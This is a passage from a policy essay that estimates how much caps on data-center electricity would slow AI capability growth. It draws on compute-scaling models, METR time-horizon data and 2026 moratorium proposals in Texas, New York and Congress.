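Laboratories need money to outbid other users, who often have profitable uses for their chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing, and Meta uses much of its share to recommend posts and ads. Laboratories would also have to pay for more efficient chips, even if they couldn't get more power. Replacing the equipment that uses OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $44 billion at the prices paid for Colossus.

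Much of that money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay later. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, and the company was reportedly doubling its spending on computing to about $6 billion a quarter. Cutting service to train a larger model would put some of this revenue at risk.

In the earlier example, a laboratory that halved the share of its computation used to serve customers could triple the share used for final training runs. Together with better chips, this would sustain fourfold annual growth in those runs for about a year. If no other company cut its service, many of the laboratory's customers would probably switch to a competitor.

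An industry-wide cap would reduce this risk because every company would be short of power. If the whole industry halved its service and the elasticity of demand were 1.1, prices would rise 88% and revenue would fall only 6%. With an elasticity of 1.5, revenue would fall 21%. A short-run elasticity may be a poor guide to such a large change. But if the elasticity is close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, companies could move a lot of power from customers to training without losing much revenue.

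They could also reduce service more selectively. Anthropic has lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models off-peak, when more chips are free. Epoch expects everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper models in a shortage, while programmers and others with valuable work keep paying for the largest ones. Small models are improving so quickly that everyday users may not get worse answers than they do now.

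## How much would a power cap slow AI capability?

Moving power from serving customers to training can postpone the effects of a cap by a few years at most. How much a longer cap would slow AI capability depends largely on how fast algorithms improve when experiments grow more slowly.

### From computation to time horizon

One measure of an AI system's capability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. AI companies' computation also grew exponentially over that period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computation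 would affect the growth of time horizons.

They start by assuming that time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training computation and *A* is the algorithmic multiplier. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments:

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is experimental compute, λ is how strongly more experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms settle at the rate that keeps this fraction constant:

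growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

These growth rates are logarithmic. If λ/β is 1, for example, doubling experimental compute every year eventually makes algorithms twice as efficient every year. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows toward zero.

Let γ be the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

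If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research computation, both grow at the same rate, *g*. Substituting for the growth of *A* gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Time horizon therefore grows in proportion to computation, as long as γ, λ and β stay constant. Halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling the computation in a training run without changing the methods lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Doubling all research computation eventually lengthens it by 85%, because the extra experiments also produce better algorithms.

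The most debatable assumption is that research depends only on experimental compute, which rules out AI researchers making algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, using an estimate that gives labor two-thirds of the weight, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

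### A test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured performance on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

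If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training computation, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not explain.

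The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual training computation with the least that could have reached the same loss. This raised R² to 0.949, although some of the shortfall remained.

These results support the first half of the argument, that more training compute lengthens time horizons at a steady rate when methods stay the same. They don't test the second half, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and that half matters more for a power cap. The historical trend can't test it either, because experiments, training runs and research staff all grew together. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two model families.

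They then applied their equation to OpenAI's projections, in which its spending on computation grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this forecast, AI systems complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

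### Freezing power under three assumptions

OpenAI's projections describe slower growth in spending. A cap that stopped AI's power use from growing at all would be more severe. The following example uses illustrative figures, not forecasts, to show roughly how much.

Suppose that before the cap, power doubles each year, performance per watt grows 1.25 times and algorithmic efficiency triples. The first two rates are derived from Pilz and colleagues' data on leading AI systems, and the third is the usual estimate. Together, the first two make physical computation grow 2.5 times a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024. With algorithmic efficiency included, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year.

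Now suppose a cap freezes power, and consider three possibilities for algorithms:

1. They keep improving 3-fold a year.
2. They depend equally on experimental compute and labor, and labor keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as computation did before the cap.
3. They depend on experimental compute alone, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

In the second case, research effort grows at the average of 0.223 for experiments (the logarithm of 1.25) and 0.916 for labor (the logarithm of 2.5). That average is 0.570, or 62% of the old rate, so algorithmic progress falls in proportion, from 1.099 to 0.683. In the third case, research effort grows at 0.223, or 24% of the old rate, and algorithmic progress falls to 0.268. The table shows the sum of the terms.

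| Growth per year, in natural logarithms | Before the cap | Algorithms unaffected | Experiments and labor matter equally | Only experiments matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance per watt | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Algorithms | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.683 | 0.268 |
| Total | 2.015 | 1.322 | 0.906 | 0.491 |
| Growth in effective compute | 7.5 times | 3.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
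| Fall in logarithmic growth | | 34% | 55% | 76% |

The 76% fall doesn't depend on how fast algorithms were improving before the cap, because algorithmic progress and physical computation slow by the same proportion. The 34% fall, which assumes the cap doesn't affect research, would be 43% if algorithms improve only 2-fold a year without growth in computation, the low end of the range suggested earlier.

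The second case is sensitive to how fast labor grows. The assumed 2.5-fold growth is between the 1.6-fold that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI's staff and the threefold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. With Whitfill and colleagues' labor figures, the fall in this example is 61%.

All of these results assume that power would have kept doubling every year without a cap. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computation would slow anyway, because every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. If power would otherwise have grown only 1.4-fold a year, freezing it would reduce the growth of effective compute by 20% in the first case and 60% in the third.

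### Adding the gains that scarcity causes

The next table adds induced gains and gives the offset share of each, measured against a yearly doubling of power.

| Induced gain per year | Offset share | Fall in growth if algorithms are unaffected | If experiments and labor matter equally | If only experiments matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 55% | 76% |
| 1.1 times | 14% | 30% | 50% | 71% |
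| 1.3 times | 38% | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 times | 100% | 0% | 21% | 41% |

These offset shares don't account for the harm to research. In the middle case, slower research sets developers back by a factor of 1.5 each year, on top of the effect of the missing power. The shortage would make AI more efficient on balance only if induced gains exceeded a factor of 1.5 a year.

The most plausible of these gains is 1.1 times a year. The earlier estimates were a single gain of about 1.16 times from buildings, power settings and faster chip replacement, and a possible 1.04 times a year from better chip designs. Together these would average 1.1 times a year over three years, though new designs would probably take longer than three years to arrive. A gain of 1.3 times a year would be almost as large as the historical trend in chip efficiency, and would have to come on top of it. To reach 2 times a year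 through algorithms, researchers would have to raise annual progress from 3 times to 6 times, with less computation for experiments than they would otherwise have.

With induced gains of 1.1 times a year, effective compute in the middle case grows at 0.906 + 0.095 = 1.001, almost exactly half the old rate. Developers take 24 months from the start of the cap to reach a capability they would have reached in 12, and they fall another six months behind for every year the cap lasts. The same capability would arrive 5 months late if the cap didn't affect research and 29 months late if research depended only on experiments.

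### Did GPT-5 break the link?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, despite being better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Most of the other leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also took less than three times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did.

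Epoch attributes this to OpenAI finding a better use for its computation. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

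GPT-5's smaller final training run does not contradict Whitfill and colleagues' equation, because the equation uses all research computation, including experiments, rather than only the final run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computation each year, as Barnett's figures suggest, OpenAI had about 2.3 times as much research computation in 2025 as in 2024. The company could have used the extra experiments to find methods that made a smaller final run sufficient.

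Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If so, the capacity to run experiments was already limiting progress at one of the world's best-supplied developers.

GPT-5 conflicts with the simplifying assumption that training and experiments grow together. It also shows that the theory is hard to disprove, because any improvement without a larger training run could come from more experiments. A real test would need a leading developer whose total research computation stopped growing, and OpenAI's kept growing.

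### Why have time horizons grown faster since 2024?

The recent speed of progress is harder to reconcile with strict proportionality. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies time horizons by 3.6 a year, and the last by 17.

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research computation had grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. If the two had stayed proportional, growth in research computation would also have had to speed up, to about 17 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computation grew only 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic. Because chips got cheaper, computation grew somewhat faster than spending, but nowhere near 17 times a year.

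Some of the acceleration may come from how METR measures time horizons. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its older set of tasks, and METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. People had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under test conditions, so METR estimated how long the others would take. METR also acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are tidier than most real work.

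*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar point with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

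Measurement problems probably don't explain everything, though. METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty.

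The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

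The acceleration has two main explanations, with different implications for a cap. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models (training that rewards successful attempts) takes a sizable fraction of computation. When reinforcement learning took 1% of the computation in a run, developers could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. If that explains most of the acceleration, it was a one-time gain, and the older relationship with computation may return.

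If AI assistance explains most of it, research depends on labor more than Whitfill and colleagues assume, and the middle case in the example is more realistic than the third. But AI assistants need chips and electricity too. Anthropic's spending on computation was also growing rapidly and had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so its progress is weak evidence of what would happen to a company with a fixed supply. METR saw no bottleneck in computation that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

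Some researchers expect AI assistance to matter much more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of computation may well not stop AI systems from accelerating their own improvement. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

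A cap would still matter even if AI labor increased greatly. If research labor in the middle case grew tenfold a year instead of 2.5-fold, with or without the cap, effective compute would grow at 2.85 without the cap and 1.74 with it, which is 39% lower. But 1.74 is only 14% below the old uncapped rate of 2.015, so people might think the cap had barely worked. This example favors the capped companies because it assumes they can increase their AI labor tenfold every year on a fixed supply of electricity.

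The recent acceleration is good evidence that capability and computation don't grow in a fixed ratio. But no leading developer's computation has stopped growing, so the acceleration isn't evidence that capability would keep growing at the same speed if that happened.

### Why the slowdown starts gradually

The worked example gives the rates that developers would eventually reach, but algorithmic progress would slow only gradually. Whitfill and colleagues expect this kind of adjustment to take months while computation is growing quickly, but it takes longer when growth has nearly stopped.

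The table shows the adjustment without induced gains. We assume λ = 1, which means that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress from any given starting point.

| Year under the cap | Fall in growth if algorithms are unaffected | If experiments and labor matter equally | If only experiments matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 41% | 47% |
| 2 | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 34% | 52% | 65% |
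| Eventually | 34% | 55% | 76% |

In the middle case with induced gains of 1.1 times a year, this adjustment reduces the delay after two years from 12 months to about 10.

Users would notice the slowdown even later. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from an electricity research institute, reports that the largest training runs now last more than 100 days, so much of the training for models released soon after the cap would have happened before it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that laboratories could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one to two years by shifting computation to training, even if their total computation grew more slowly.

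Some delays work against developers. If companies kept their normal schedule for replacing chips, average performance per watt might barely rise in the first year, as in the example of aging chips. The first-year figures in the table would then be too low.

### Savings that work only once

A developer can also train for longer. A run that lasts nine months instead of 100 days does 2.7 times as much computation with the same power, which would make up for about 17 months without growth in the power available for training. But the chips can't run experiments or serve customers during those extra months, so the company's total computation doesn't increase.

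Developers have already used much of the scope for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

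One-time savings like this can make AI look more adaptable than it is. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run in 2030 would use power 24 times as efficiently as Llama 3.1 405B's did. It expected a factor of 4 from better hardware, 2 from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and 3 from longer runs. Only the hardware can keep improving at the same rate for long, and the other two make up more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

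A power shortage might lead companies to make such changes earlier than planned. The gain would last only until they would have made the changes anyway. For example, if a power cap leads a company to move to shorter numbers two years early, the early move helps it for those two years but not afterward, compared with having no cap.

### When the cap ends

Suppose a cap freezes power for two years, and the shortage doesn't lead to any extra efficiency gains. In the middle case, developers end up with a quarter of the power they would have had, and their algorithms are about 1.5 times less efficient than without the cap. Together, these losses put them almost 11 months behind.

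What happens after the cap ends depends on what companies built during it. If they kept buying chips and preparing sites and generators, they could quadruple their power as soon as it ended. They would then be behind only in algorithms, by about two and a half months of progress, and that gap would shrink as research returned to its old scale.

Something similar could happen with training runs. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept adding data centers while the computation used to train their leading models grew slowly, which left room for a sudden jump later.

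If the cap also stopped companies from buying chips and building power supplies, they would have to resume growth from the capped power level when the cap ended. Even if power went back to doubling every year, it would remain two years behind where it would have been without the cap. The delay in AI capability would then settle at about 13 months.

Under a lasting cap, the delay would keep growing, by five to seven months a year in the middle case. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they might never turn on. So a two-year freeze could delay AI capability by anywhere from a few months to more than a year, depending largely on whether companies expected the freeze to end.

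## Would power limits still be useful for slowing AI?

Some people want AI to advance more slowly to give researchers more time to learn how to make it safe. A power cap might still appeal to them even though efficiency makes up for some of the missing power. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, in which research depends equally on experiments and labor, each year of a lasting cap delays AI capability by five to seven months. The value of this delay depends on how governments design the cap, what happens when it ends, and who else gains from the efficiency it encourages.

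### Limits in force and proposed in 2026

Most limits that American governments adopted or proposed in 2026 stop new data centers from opening without restricting existing ones. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. According to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), the queue for that grid held more than 1,800 projects, mostly data centers, with requests totaling over five times the grid's record peak demand. The pause didn't apply to data centers with their own generators or to those in places such as El Paso, which the grid doesn't cover. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays.

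Abbott also halted environmental permits in September, but La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that state officials resumed reviewing them in November, before the grid operator had published its findings. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in that month's election, had promised to keep projects paused until legislators passed stricter laws. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* quotes a report saying that she wants data centers to benefit their communities, "not stop them entirely."

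In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers that would use more than 50 megawatts. Her order exempts hospitals, research centers and education facilities, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The order may not stop many projects, since Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) counts only six data centers being planned there in February. Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* reports that about 100 towns and counties, mostly in the Midwest and Southeast, have their own moratoriums.

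Even the Texas pause would do little to slow AI. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion piece against moratoriums, Lacalle (2026) says that the pause put almost 20% of planned US data center capacity at risk of delay, and that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing in early 2026. If Texas permanently blocked all of that capacity and none of it moved elsewhere, the world would add about 16% less AI power each year, so power would grow 1.84-fold a year instead of doubling. By the earlier method, growth in effective compute would fall by only 4% to 6%.

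The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would go much further. Sanders called for a national moratorium again after the November elections. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and several other matters. It covers any site that developers use to build AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with closely packed computing equipment. If "upgrading" includes replacing old chips, the bill would also block most of the gains in performance per watt that developers would keep under a simple power cap.

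### Who wants to slow AI this way

New York and Texas were mainly responding to worries about electricity bills, water and noise. Sanders shares those worries, but his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* also describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." He said it would provide "the time to figure out how to ensure that AI is safe," according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026).

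Steller (2026), in the Arizona newspaper column *Data center opposition is about gaining some control*, argues that data centers are a "pinch point" where technology companies don't have all the power. The public has few other ways to influence AI, and companies need permission to build data centers. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* argues that the party should support a moratorium together with a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

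Several writers who take the dangers of AI seriously still reject the bill. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an online essay, predicts that a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI only by months, because companies would spend their money on better research using existing computers. The essay favors an international treaty against superintelligence instead, and warns that the bill could make AI safety look like a left-wing environmental cause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, likewise thinks that advocates of a pause are making a political mistake, even if they are right about the risks.

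Nat Purser, a technology policy advocate, asks in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* what Congress would do with the extra time. She suggests that it fund an AI safety institute with the power to require tests of leading models, which Congress could do without a moratorium. She also objects that the bill tries to slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings to limit computation.

Not everyone in the AI safety movement objects to the alliance. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't consider a moratorium good policy, but would accept parts of one to strengthen the coalition against unrestricted AI.

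### What a cap would buy

A delay of a few months, which the earlier estimate also gives for a one-year freeze, is a small benefit for such a disruptive measure. But a three-year freeze would put developers about 15 months behind, even with the efficiency gains that scarcity is likely to cause.

A power cap is also easier to enforce than most rules about AI. A large data center needs land and either a grid connection or generators, and a 100-megawatt site in the United States takes about two years to build, according to Lacalle. Officials can find such a site and measure its electricity use without knowing anything about the models inside. To enforce a rule against a particular training method, they would have to inspect a company's software.

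Seeing a building is only a start, though. When Abbott ordered his audit, no state or federal agency had a database of data centers, and some operators in Texas had failed to answer a survey about their power and water use. By early November, 93% of the 465 projects the Texas grid operator contacted had supplied information. Companies probably answered because the state could refuse to connect them to the grid, but that threat is weaker for those with their own generators.

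### The jump when a cap ends

A commenter on the essay about Sanders's bill raised the possibility of a "capabilities overhang," in which developers suddenly get far more electricity when a cap ends and build dangerous systems before anyone has learned to handle them.

In the middle case, scarcity improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 a year. Without a three-year freeze, power would grow eightfold over the same period.

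| After three years | Effective compute compared with the start | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 420 times | None |
| Cap still in force | 33 times | 15 months |
| Cap lifted and power rises eightfold at once | 260 times | 3 months |

The cap delays AI by 15 months, but lifting it removes 12 months of that delay. Developers would make about a year's worth of progress in the time it took to switch on their new chips and train a model. The remaining three months of delay come from slower research.

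If the cap had not slowed research at all, developers would end up nearly two months ahead of where they would have been without it, because they would have the same amount of power as without the cap, plus the extra efficiency that scarcity had caused. This requires all of the extra efficiency to last, which is unlikely. For instance, companies that had slowed their chips to save power would probably speed them up again.

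An immediate eightfold rise in power is also unlikely. Starting from the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, it would take another 210 gigawatts. At the price per gigawatt of xAI's Colossus, the chips and other hardware would cost nearly $5 trillion, and companies would earn nothing from them until the cap ended. A single developer could manage an eightfold increase more easily. OpenAI would need about $310 billion of hardware to expand its 1.9 gigawatts of capacity eightfold, though chips it bought early would be out of date by the time it could use them.

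Governments can make the jump smaller. A ban on construction leaves companies with no buildings to put new chips in, so lifting it would lead to about two years of building instead of a sudden rise. According to the essay, companies could still prepare energy supplies during the ban, which would shorten the wait. A government could also lift a power cap in stages. If it let power double every six months, an eightfold rise would take a year and a half. In the middle case, effective compute would then grow about a third faster than before the cap, which is much easier to prepare for than a year's progress all at once.

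The jump would matter less if researchers had used the delay to make AI safer, but the commenter doubted that they would. Safety experiments also need computing, so a cap could slow them too unless companies or governments reserved some power for them.

### Smaller developers catching up

Better efficiency also lets more people build powerful AI. When computation gets cheaper or a model needs less of it, developers can reach a given level of performance with less money, so more of them can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. For example, the cost of training a program to identify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

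The performance effect is that any given budget buys a better model. Large developers benefit too, so they move on to new capabilities while small developers catch up with old ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at large developers. Before those capabilities spread, governments and companies have a chance to build defenses, for example by using the most advanced models to find and fix software flaws before criminals can exploit them.

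Large developers have kept a larger lead by increasing their spending faster than everyone else. A power cap would prevent some of that, while leaving small developers with as much power as they already used. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times the leading developer's current effective compute, and a small developer has a hundredth of the leader's. The small developer's computation grows 25% a year as chips improve, with or without a cap. The table uses the eventual growth rates from the earlier estimate and assumes no extra gains from scarcity.

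| | Years until the leader has the capability | Years until the small developer has it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.3 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Cap, research unaffected | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Cap, experiments and labor matter equally | 5.1 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

If the cap doesn't slow research, the capability appears more than a year later but spreads when it would have without the cap, which leaves less time to prepare. If the cap does slow research, the capability both appears and spreads later.

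People who mainly fear that a leading laboratory will lose control of its AI have reason to favor a power cap whether or not it slows research, while those who mainly fear misuse by small groups have reason to favor one only if it does. For people worried about misuse, efficiency gains from scarcity are a drawback, at least when they come from published algorithms that anyone can use, though better cooling at a large data center wouldn't help a small group much.

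The true gaps are probably shorter than those in the table, because small developers can copy methods and train on larger models' answers. Some developers also publish the parameters of their finished models, which gives everyone the capability at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that developers cannot undo such a release.

### Rules based on the size of training runs

As methods improve, governments have to keep lowering any limit on the size of training runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today, and a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would not cover it. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that supervising the largest users of computation can address the most severe risks "at least for a time."

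A power cap would slow this erosion if it slowed research. In the middle case, algorithms would become about 13 times as efficient over three years instead of 27 times, so governments could lower their thresholds more gradually. Any efficiency gains caused by scarcity would speed the erosion, but the plausible gains are smaller than the loss from slower research.

Power limits that apply only above a minimum size have the same weakness. Based on the earlier figures for a 100-megawatt site, a 20-megawatt data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months. That is enough for the final training run of a recent frontier model, though not for the experiments behind it. New York's order would not cover such a site because it applies only above 50 megawatts. Sanders's bill would, because it covers data centers based on what they do, regardless of size, but officials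 would then have to find out what small data centers were running.

### Moving somewhere with more power

Local limits are especially easy to avoid. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute takes this as a reason for a national moratorium. But Allison Schrager, an economist who opposes such limits, argues in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* that control over data centers is largely an illusion because another state will always build them.

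A national limit would be harder to avoid but could still push data centers abroad. Purser points out that computing in Southeast Asia kept growing during Singapore's pause, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also cites a forecast that data center capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts over five years.

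Those numbers are small compared with the growth that a cap would stop. If AI power kept doubling, the world would add about 30 gigawatts in one year, more than ten times what the Middle East is expected to add in five years. A strict US limit could therefore slow the industry for a few years, until other countries built enough to replace the sites the US didn't build. Sanders's bill would extend that period by restricting exports of computing equipment to countries without similar rules. Purser thinks this would waste American influence on labor and environmental demands that have little to do with AI safety. Purser also thinks long restrictions encourage other countries to make their own chips.

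China is the hardest case for power limits because it already has the electricity. By Lacalle's figures, its data center capacity will grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Reason that Sanders's bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act." The DeepSeek minutes suggest that Chinese developers are 12 to 18 months behind. If so, and if they kept their current pace, they would catch up with American companies under a freeze in roughly two to four years. But they have relied partly on copying American methods, so they would probably slow down too. China is also short of advanced chips, which makes its plentiful electricity less useful for AI.

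A short national cap could therefore gain some time without an agreement with China. A long cap would need either an agreement or export controls strong enough to keep Chinese developers short of chips.

### Capping power or capping computation

A government could instead limit the number of operations that a company's chips may perform. Both kinds of limit reward better algorithms, but only a power limit lets a company perform more operations by switching to chips that use less electricity for each one. Under a limit on operations, those chips would still lower the company's electricity bill.

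The difference is large. The table compares how much each cap would reduce growth in effective compute in the earlier example, assuming no extra gains from scarcity.

| | Power frozen | Computation frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms unaffected | 34% | 45% |
| Experiments and labor matter equally | 55% | 73% |
| Only experiments matter | 76% | 100% |

In the last case, a freeze on computation would eventually stop progress, while a power cap would still let companies run more experiments every year as chips improved.

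Lifting a computation cap could also cause a bigger jump in computation than lifting a power cap. Without any cap, computation would have grown about 16-fold over three years and power eightfold, so lifting a computation cap would let companies use the gains in chips as well as the missing power. They would need to have already bought the hardware.

A cap on power is easier to enforce than a cap on computation. Inspectors can meter electricity, but to limit computation they would have to know how many chips a company has, how fast each model of chip runs and how long it runs. They would also have to decide how to count 4-bit and 16-bit operations. However, power use becomes a less informative measure of computation as chips become more efficient. If chip efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, in five years a 20-megawatt site will be able to do as much work as an 86-megawatt site does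 now.

Both kinds of cap affect safe work as well as dangerous work. Because companies can move power from customers to training, users might notice a cap before the leading researchers did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI. A limit on total power applies to both. To protect ordinary services, a government would have to limit training and research directly. It could also use a power cap to restrict how much computing companies had available to break those rules.
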